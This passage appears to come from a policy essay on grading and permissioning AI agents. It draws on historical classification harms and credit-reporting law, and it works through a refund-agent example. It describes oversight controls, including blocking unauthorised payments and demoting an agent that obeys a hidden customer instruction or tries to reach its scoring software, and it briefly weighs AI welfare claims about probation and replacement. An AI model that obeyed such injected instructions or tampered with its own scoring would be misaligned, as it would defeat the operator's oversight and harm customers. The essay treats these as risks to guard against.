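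Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000. By 2025 the state had recognised roughly 40,000 of some 70,000 compensation applicants as victims. The risk model did not cause all of this harm. Many families came under suspicion because officials were investigating their childminding agency, and the repayment rule would have been just as harsh without the model.

### Inaccurate sorting and unjust purposes

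Better measurement would have helped in some of these cases much more than in others.

| Case | Main error of measurement | Wrong even if accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Officials guessed at race from appearance and habits | Yes: the purpose was white supremacy |
| United States | One grade covered every household in an area | Yes, where race or integration counted against an area |
| England | A school's past results limited a pupil's grade | Much less so: the purpose was legitimate |
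| Netherlands | Mistakes on a form counted as signs of fraud | Yes: in scoring by nationality and in the penalty |

A more accurate system of race classification would have done more harm. Thousands of people whom the law regarded as coloured lived as white, and each was an error from the government's point of view. David Wong was born in China to Chinese parents, but officials gave him a white identity card after his neighbours in Durban swore that they accepted him as white. Parliament then changed the law, which made the classification more consistent and closed this means of escape.

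The American case is harder because the lenders' forecasts may have been right. According to Fishback and colleagues' study of loans, the FHA correctly believed that house prices fell when Black families moved into white areas, because many white people would not live beside them. A lender who wanted only to avoid losses had reason to use that forecast. But the agency's refusal to insure loans in such areas made it harder for anyone to buy there and probably lowered prices further. It also penalized Black families for other people's prejudice. More accurate data on house prices would not have solved either problem.

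Dutch officials had a legitimate purpose, preventing fraud, but pursued it by unjust means. Perfect detection would have spared parents who had made no mistake, but a parent who had underpaid by €100 would still have had to return €10,000. In England, pupils mainly needed better measurement. If Ofqual could have predicted every exam result exactly, few pupils would have been worse off than in a normal year, though pupils would still have lost the chance to do better than anyone expected.

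How quickly an error was corrected depended less on its size than on whether people could see it and act together. English pupils all received their grades on the same morning and could compare them with what their teachers had expected. They and their parents protested at once, and the teachers' grades were available to use instead, so the model lasted four days. Dutch parents faced the tax administration one family at a time, and many did not know for years that others had the same problem. American homeowners had never seen their grades, so they could not contest them. In South Africa, anyone who appealed exposed their family to a board that could question relatives and examine their hair and skin. One man who had to prove that he was white said the worst part was that trying to prove it made people suspect he wasn't.

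## Which protections a grading scheme needs, and whom they protect

The way race boards, intelligence testers and tax officials treated people suggests an argument against grading AI systems:

1. Graders judge a system by proxies, such as a test score or its maker's country.
2. Proxies produce errors, and wrong low grades fall most heavily on safe systems from groups with a bad record.
3. A low grade can stop a system from producing the evidence that would correct it.
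4. Officials and testers wronged people when they sorted them in this way.
5. AI systems don't differ from people in any way that matters here.
6. Grading AI systems therefore repeats the wrong.

The first three steps hold for at least some current schemes. Step 4 is true but groups together different wrongs: an unjust purpose in South Africa, mostly inaccuracy in England's exam grades, and ruinous penalties in the Netherlands. A scheme for refund agents could repeat England's inaccuracy without sharing apartheid's purpose. Step 5 is the weakest.

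### Products, rights and copies

A safety body can crash a few cars and give every car of that model the same rating, and nobody thinks this wrongs the untested cars. A manufacturer can recall a whole batch of kettles because three caught fire. Software also has no established right to equal treatment or to be judged on its own merits. An AI refund agent on probation loses nothing that a court would recognise, whereas a person whom officials misclassify can lose a home.

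Copies of one model are also more alike than the members of any human group. This is a good reason to give every identical copy the same grade, but a much weaker reason to grade by model family, and it does not justify a list of countries.

These replies defeat step 5 for today's software unless some AI systems have interests of their own. But wrong grades still harm people.

### The people behind a wrong grade

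Wrong grades harm customers as well as shops, and a grade that is too low also reduces the developer's sales. Losing a few sales could put a developer with only one product out of business.

Smaller firms are also less able to pay for the evidence that would correct a grade. Suppose an independent assessment costs $50,000. A supplier with 1,000 customers can recover that by charging each one $50, but a supplier with ten customers would have to charge each one $5,000.

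The scheme Hsu and colleagues propose for banks could widen this gap. An institution that builds many agents on its own platform could have the platform's controls verified once and apply the result to every agent on it. A firm with a single agent can't spread the cost this way. Hsu and colleagues suggest that shared benchmarks could help banks that can't afford their own tests, but expect these to be the most expensive part of the programme to build.

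A narrower argument therefore still holds, which is that a grading scheme wrongs people if it does them serious and avoidable harm through errors they can't see or contest. This argument doesn't depend on any claim about the interests of software. It also applies to fewer errors, since a wrong grade that loses a large company a few sales is not comparable to the debts of the Dutch parents.

### Whether an AI system could be wronged

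Some philosophers would defend step 5 for certain AI systems, though not necessarily for any that exist now. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that two beings can deserve different moral consideration only if they differ in some relevant way. They then argue that an AI could have no such difference from a human being, and so would deserve similar consideration.

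In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have a robust form of agency, either of which might be enough for moral status. They ask companies to start assessing their systems for both. In *AI Wellbeing*, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini go further and argue that some existing language agents may have wellbeing because they have something like beliefs and desires.

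Joanna Bryson argued in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) that people remain fully responsible for the robots they design and own. In her view, treating robots as persons diverts concern from people who need it and helps owners escape blame. The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that computation is enough for consciousness, which he thinks probably depends on being alive.

Behaviour can't easily settle the dispute. Jonathan Birch points out in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) that language models learn from human writing and can therefore reproduce the signs by which people recognise feeling. An agent could have learned in the same way to say that it minds being on probation or that it checks every claim carefully, so its saying either is weak evidence that it's true.

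Schwitzgebel and Garza's argument is hard to reject, but it is about possible systems and doesn't show that a refund agent is one of them. Bryson gives good reasons not to build machines with interests, but they don't show that we would owe such a machine nothing if it were built.

Even if today's agents had interests, a low tier might not harm them. Closer supervision is not obviously bad for an agent, and a high tier may only bring it more work. Being replaced could matter more, as when AWS's system demotes an agent for a low safety score and reinstalls an earlier version. It is also unclear whether any interests would belong to the weights, to a running copy or to a single conversation. This uncertainty is a poor reason to relax a grade that protects customers, but it does support keeping the replaced version and its records, which are cheap to store and which the shop needs anyway to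 investigate what went wrong.

### Permission for one task, with separate results

A general grade lets evidence from one task justify permission for another. Hsu and colleagues avoid this by limiting each Agent Reliability Profile to one deployment. Every claim in a Profile can also be tested. The claim about the setting is false if the agent keeps working after a request takes it outside that setting, and the claim about controls is false if a documented control is missing from the running system.

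In one example, a bank's agent investigates payments that have gone wrong. It may read records, analyse them, draft documents and write internal notes, but it may not move money or contact customers. If it tries to move money, software blocks the attempt and records it. These limits protect the bank's customers even if everyone is impressed by the agent's general ability.

Narrow permissions take work to write and maintain, and they can miss what agents do together. One agent might retrieve account details, another prepare a transaction and a third submit it, so the group moves money even though no single agent could. Hsu and colleagues would therefore test the whole group.

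They also keep test results separate, with a minimum for each, and treat the quality of the evidence the same way. If an independent assessor has tested an agent's actions but the bank has only documents describing its controls, the overall level of assurance is the lower of the two.

Separate results are harder to use than a single number. A busy manager given six scores may average them informally, with weights nobody has examined. The report should state which results would block permission on their own. It should also distinguish a missing result from a bad one, as Hood's draft does by allowing a component score to be blank. Otherwise a new supplier could appear careless just because nobody had tested its agent.

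### Grades that expire

A grade can remain in force after the system it describes has changed. In Hsu and colleagues' examples, a Profile lasts at most one month, even if nothing about the agent changes. They also mention having a grade lapse after a set number of days unless someone renews it based on new information. An automatic lapse is safer where a supplier can change a hosted model without telling the operator, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the change.

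Expiry means up to a dozen renewals a year, which is again hardest on small firms. It could also discourage useful updates. If fixing a security flaw suspends an agent's permission to make payments, its operator has a reason to postpone the fix.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes faster renewal for minor updates. This would reduce the problem, but the supplier should not decide alone which updates are minor, since a short change to an agent's instructions can greatly change its behavior. When a grade expires, the agent should go back to needing human approval rather than be shut down. The operator could then install the fix immediately and lose only some employee time.

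### Random trials and published error rates

A random trial can show how often a scheme wrongly flags agents that, without the trial, would never get to work. In the earlier market of 10,000 refund agents, a test flagged 585, of which only 90 were unsafe. The grader could choose 60 of the flagged agents at random and let each draft 300 small refunds for employees to approve.

On average, nine of the 60 would be unsafe. If the trial identified them correctly, the grader could conclude that between about 8 and 26 per cent of all flagged agents were unsafe, a wide range but enough to refute a claim that most were. Reviewing the refunds would take 300 hours at a minute each.

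Agents for the trial should be chosen at random, because suppliers would otherwise volunteer their best ones. Reviewers should not see the grades. The operator must cover any losses, since the customers didn't agree to take part in an experiment. Where a single failure could be catastrophic, the trial has to run in a simulation, and its results will be less certain.

Trials like these would give low-graded suppliers a reason to improve, since a good agent would have some chance of proving itself. They would also let graders publish accurate error rates. A grader should report the share of safe agents it flagged, the share of flagged agents that were safe, the share of unsafe agents it passed, and the share of passed agents that were unsafe. Separate figures for each task would show where the test works badly, and separate figures for small and large suppliers would show whether it makes more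 errors with one group.

Publication can also put careful graders at a disadvantage, because a grader that looks hard for its mistakes will report more of them than one that doesn't, and buyers may prefer the careless grader. All graders should therefore have to use the same definitions and report how they searched. Hsu and colleagues leave open for future research which measures best predict real incidents, so their scheme can't yet supply the figure a buyer would most want.

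### Assessors who don't depend on the result

Suppliers and operators both benefit from a favourable grade, and an outside assessor can catch what they overlook or conceal. But an assessor whom the supplier chooses and pays also has a reason to be generous. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies paid by the issuers of mortgage securities gave top grades to many securities that later failed.

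An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution.

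A registry could assign AI assessors in the same way. Hsu and colleagues leave the rules on qualifications and conflicts of interest for later, and haven't settled whether an assessor should work on site or receive the evidence elsewhere. They reserve independent testing for higher-risk agents because it costs more than self-assessment. Self-assessment is sensible for an agent that handles $20 refunds, but an agent that can empty an account needs an assessor whom its supplier didn't choose.

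### What credit reporting law provides

People have contested secret scores in American credit reporting for decades. A consumer reporting agency collects information about a person's debts and payments, which lenders use to decide whether to lend. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 was meant to make this sorting correctable while letting it continue. The CFPB, the federal consumer-finance regulator, quotes a 1969 Senate statement that called the agencies "absolutely essential" to the credit economy.

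A person can start by asking to see their file. The U.S. Code's *Disclosures to consumers* requires an agency to disclose everything in it, though that paragraph does not require the agency to reveal credit scores. The file matters because it contains facts the person can check, such as whether a payment recorded as late was actually on time.

The person can then dispute an entry. The U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* gives the agency these duties:

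1. It must investigate without charge, normally within 30 days, and tell whoever supplied the information about the dispute within five business days. If it dismisses a dispute as frivolous, it must explain why.
2. It must delete or correct an entry that is wrong, incomplete or impossible to verify. It can't restore a deleted entry unless the supplier of the information certifies that it is complete and accurate.
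3. It must send the person written results and a revised report. If the dispute remains unresolved, the person can add a short statement, which the agency must include or summarise in later reports.
4. If the person asks, it must notify those who recently received the deleted or disputed information. This reaches back two years for employers and six months for others.

The rule on unverifiable entries puts the burden of proof on the agency. Dutch parents faced the opposite rule.

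Notice matters because people can't dispute a report they don't know about. Under the U.S. Code's *Public record information for employment purposes*, an agency that sends an employer damaging public records must either tell the person at the time or keep strict procedures to ensure that the records are complete and current. The Code also requires anyone who denies a person credit because of a report to notify them, name the agency and disclose any credit score used. The notice must include the range of possible scores and the main factors that lowered the person's score. This tells the person what to check without requiring anyone to reveal the formula.

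People do get mistakes corrected by using these rights. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission reported that one in five people in its study had an error that an agency corrected after a dispute. About one in twenty had corrections large enough to move them into a better risk category. But a person can dispute only the facts in the file, not whether the formula predicts repayment. The agency also can't give the specific reasons for a lending decision, because the lender makes it. A separate law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the lender to give them.

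### Copying the secrecy without the rights

Hood's draft would let credit bureaus score agents by secret formulas. Because the Fair Credit Reporting Act defines a consumer as an individual, an agent or the company that supplies it would have the rights above only if a bureau offered them voluntarily.

In the draft's example, an agent has an overall score of 0.78 and component scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.85, with the component for its reputation with other agents left blank. The four known scores average 0.825, so the issuer may have given extra weight to the 0.70 for past behaviour or marked the agent down for having no reputation. The supplier would have reason to improve the agent in the first case and to find it more partners in the second, but can't tell which applies without the formula or the main factors.

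Hood advises services to treat an agent with a score of zero as if it no longer existed. The draft doesn't yet specify how to move an agent between identity tiers or how to combine evidence from several issuers, and leaves both to a later version. Credit law requires the nationwide agencies to have a system for sharing corrections with one another, but an agent's supplier might have to correct the same false report with each issuer separately.

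An issuer that refreshed a score every five minutes would produce 8,640 scores during a 30-day dispute. Correcting one of them would achieve nothing, so the supplier needs the right to correct the underlying record and have the issuer recalculate the score from it.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, warn that even a completed task may lack reliable records for updating a reputation or settling a dispute. They propose shared ledgers that reveal tampering, but accept that a ledger can't establish whether the information in it is true, so a securely stored complaint could still be false.

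Credit law's rule that unverifiable reports must be deleted needs changing for agents, because a grader that followed it might discard the only warning that an agent leaks customer data. An unverifiable report should be enough to trigger a new test, but not to keep an agent in a low tier.

### Who could appeal for an agent

The supplier, the operator and customers should all be able to challenge an agent's record, and someone other than the original grader should decide. The supplier loses sales and knows how the agent works, but it may find it cheaper to release a new version than to appeal the old one's grade. The operator has the logs and may want the agent back at work. A customer may be the only person who knows that the agent refused a valid claim.

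Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, proposes making agents "legally identifiable business entities", with one body carrying out tasks and another judging the results. The working paper comes from the foundation behind the platform it describes, so it is weak evidence that the design would work. Separating the judge from the parties is a good idea, but it doesn't require agents to be legal persons. If an agent could be liable in its own name, its owners might try to leave their debts with it. If good evidence emerges that some systems have interests, an independent guardian would represent them better than a supplier with a product to sell.

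An appeal is a second test, and it can also be wrong. Suppose all 585 flagged agents appeal, at $300 each, and the appeals are as accurate as the first test but their errors are unrelated to its errors. The appeals would clear about 470 safe agents and nine unsafe ones. If wrongly distrusting an agent costs $1,000, the appeals would save $470,000 and cost $175,500 to run.

Whether the appeals are worthwhile depends on how much harm the nine unsafe agents do. If each does $5,000 of harm, the appeals still produce a net gain of about $250,000 overall. If each does $50,000, the appeals produce a net loss of about $155,000. Appeals should therefore be easy for low-risk permissions and demanding for dangerous ones. A successful appeal can also restore permission in stages.

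### The case for coarse tiers

All these protections take time and money, which is a serious argument for a few simple tiers. When a new kind of attack appears, an operator can move every agent in a tier to human approval within minutes, but might need weeks to revise hundreds of separate permissions. The Bank of New York Mellon reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents, and no bank could give each of their projects an independent assessment every month.

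Coarse tiers are also hard to negotiate away. Hsu and colleagues list 12 kinds of action, which allow 4,096 (2¹²) sets of permitted actions. A large supplier that is refused one set can ask for a slightly narrower one, and a manager who wants the product may agree. A rule that no agent may move money without independent testing gives them much less to negotiate. It also protects small suppliers, who would probably get fewer exceptions than large ones.

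A wrong tier does more damage in a simple grading scheme because it restricts many safe agents at once. Secrecy makes this worse because outsiders can't check the threshold, as with the American government's classified benchmark.

Coarse tiers work best as limits on severe harm, with narrower permissions for particular tasks beneath them. An agent could then do only what both its tier and its permission for the task allow. A supplier could challenge a factual mistake about which limit applies, but good behaviour on small tasks would not raise the limit. Any exception should be public so that competitors can ask for the same treatment.

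### The refund agent graded again

The shop can now replace its agent's single score with permissions for particular refunds.

| Refund | What the agent may do | Evidence the shop needs |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $50, to the original card | Pay alone | Tests on 1,500 recent requests, plus adversarial tests |
| $50 to $500, to the original card | Draft a decision for an employee to approve | The same tests on requests of this size |
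| Over $500 | Collect documents for an employee | Tests that it reveals no other customer's data |
| Any amount, to a different card | Nothing: software blocks the payment | None |

Suppose the agent makes 30 undeserved payments in the 1,500 tests, or 2 per cent. With 95 per cent confidence, its true rate is below about 2.7 per cent, so the expected loss on a $50 refund is at most $1.35. If an employee's review costs $1.50, the agent can reasonably pay without one. At the same error rate, a $500 refund could lose $13.50 on average, so the review is still worth its cost.

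The shop reports wrongly refused claims separately, because they cost the customer money, not the shop. It also returns the agent to full approval, whatever its average score, if the agent obeys an instruction hidden in a customer's message, reveals another customer's details or tries to reach the software that scores it.

An agent's permission to pay claims without approval lasts one month and ends early if the model, tools or payment limit changes. After that, it needs approval to pay until it passes again. If it loses permission because of wrong payments, the shop gives it ten randomly chosen small claims a day to draft, which adds 300 new cases to its record in 30 days. The reviewers don't see its grade. An agent that loses permission because it obeyed a hidden instruction has to pass new adversarial tests instead.

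When the shop lowers the agent's tier, it gives the supplier the main reasons and the relevant log entries, but not its hidden test questions. Suppose the log shows a wrong payment of $400, and the supplier finds that an employee had raised the limit to $500 by mistake. The shop corrects the record to show that the excessive limit was its own error, but the record still shows that the agent approved an undeserved claim. Within 30 days, a manager who had no part in the demotion decides whether it stands, and the agent works under approval in the meantime.

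When the agent refuses a claim, the customer learns why and can ask an employee to review it. The shop counts how often employees reverse the agent's decisions and shares the figures with the supplier every quarter. It pays for an independent assessor only if it wants the agent to handle large refunds alone.

Letting the agent pay a $50 refund saves $1.50 in review and loses about $1 in undeserved payments, so the shop gains about 50 cents per refund. A shop with 100 such refunds a day would gain about $1,500 a month, which might pay for the monthly tests. A shop with ten a day would gain about $150 a month and should probably keep approving every payment itself.
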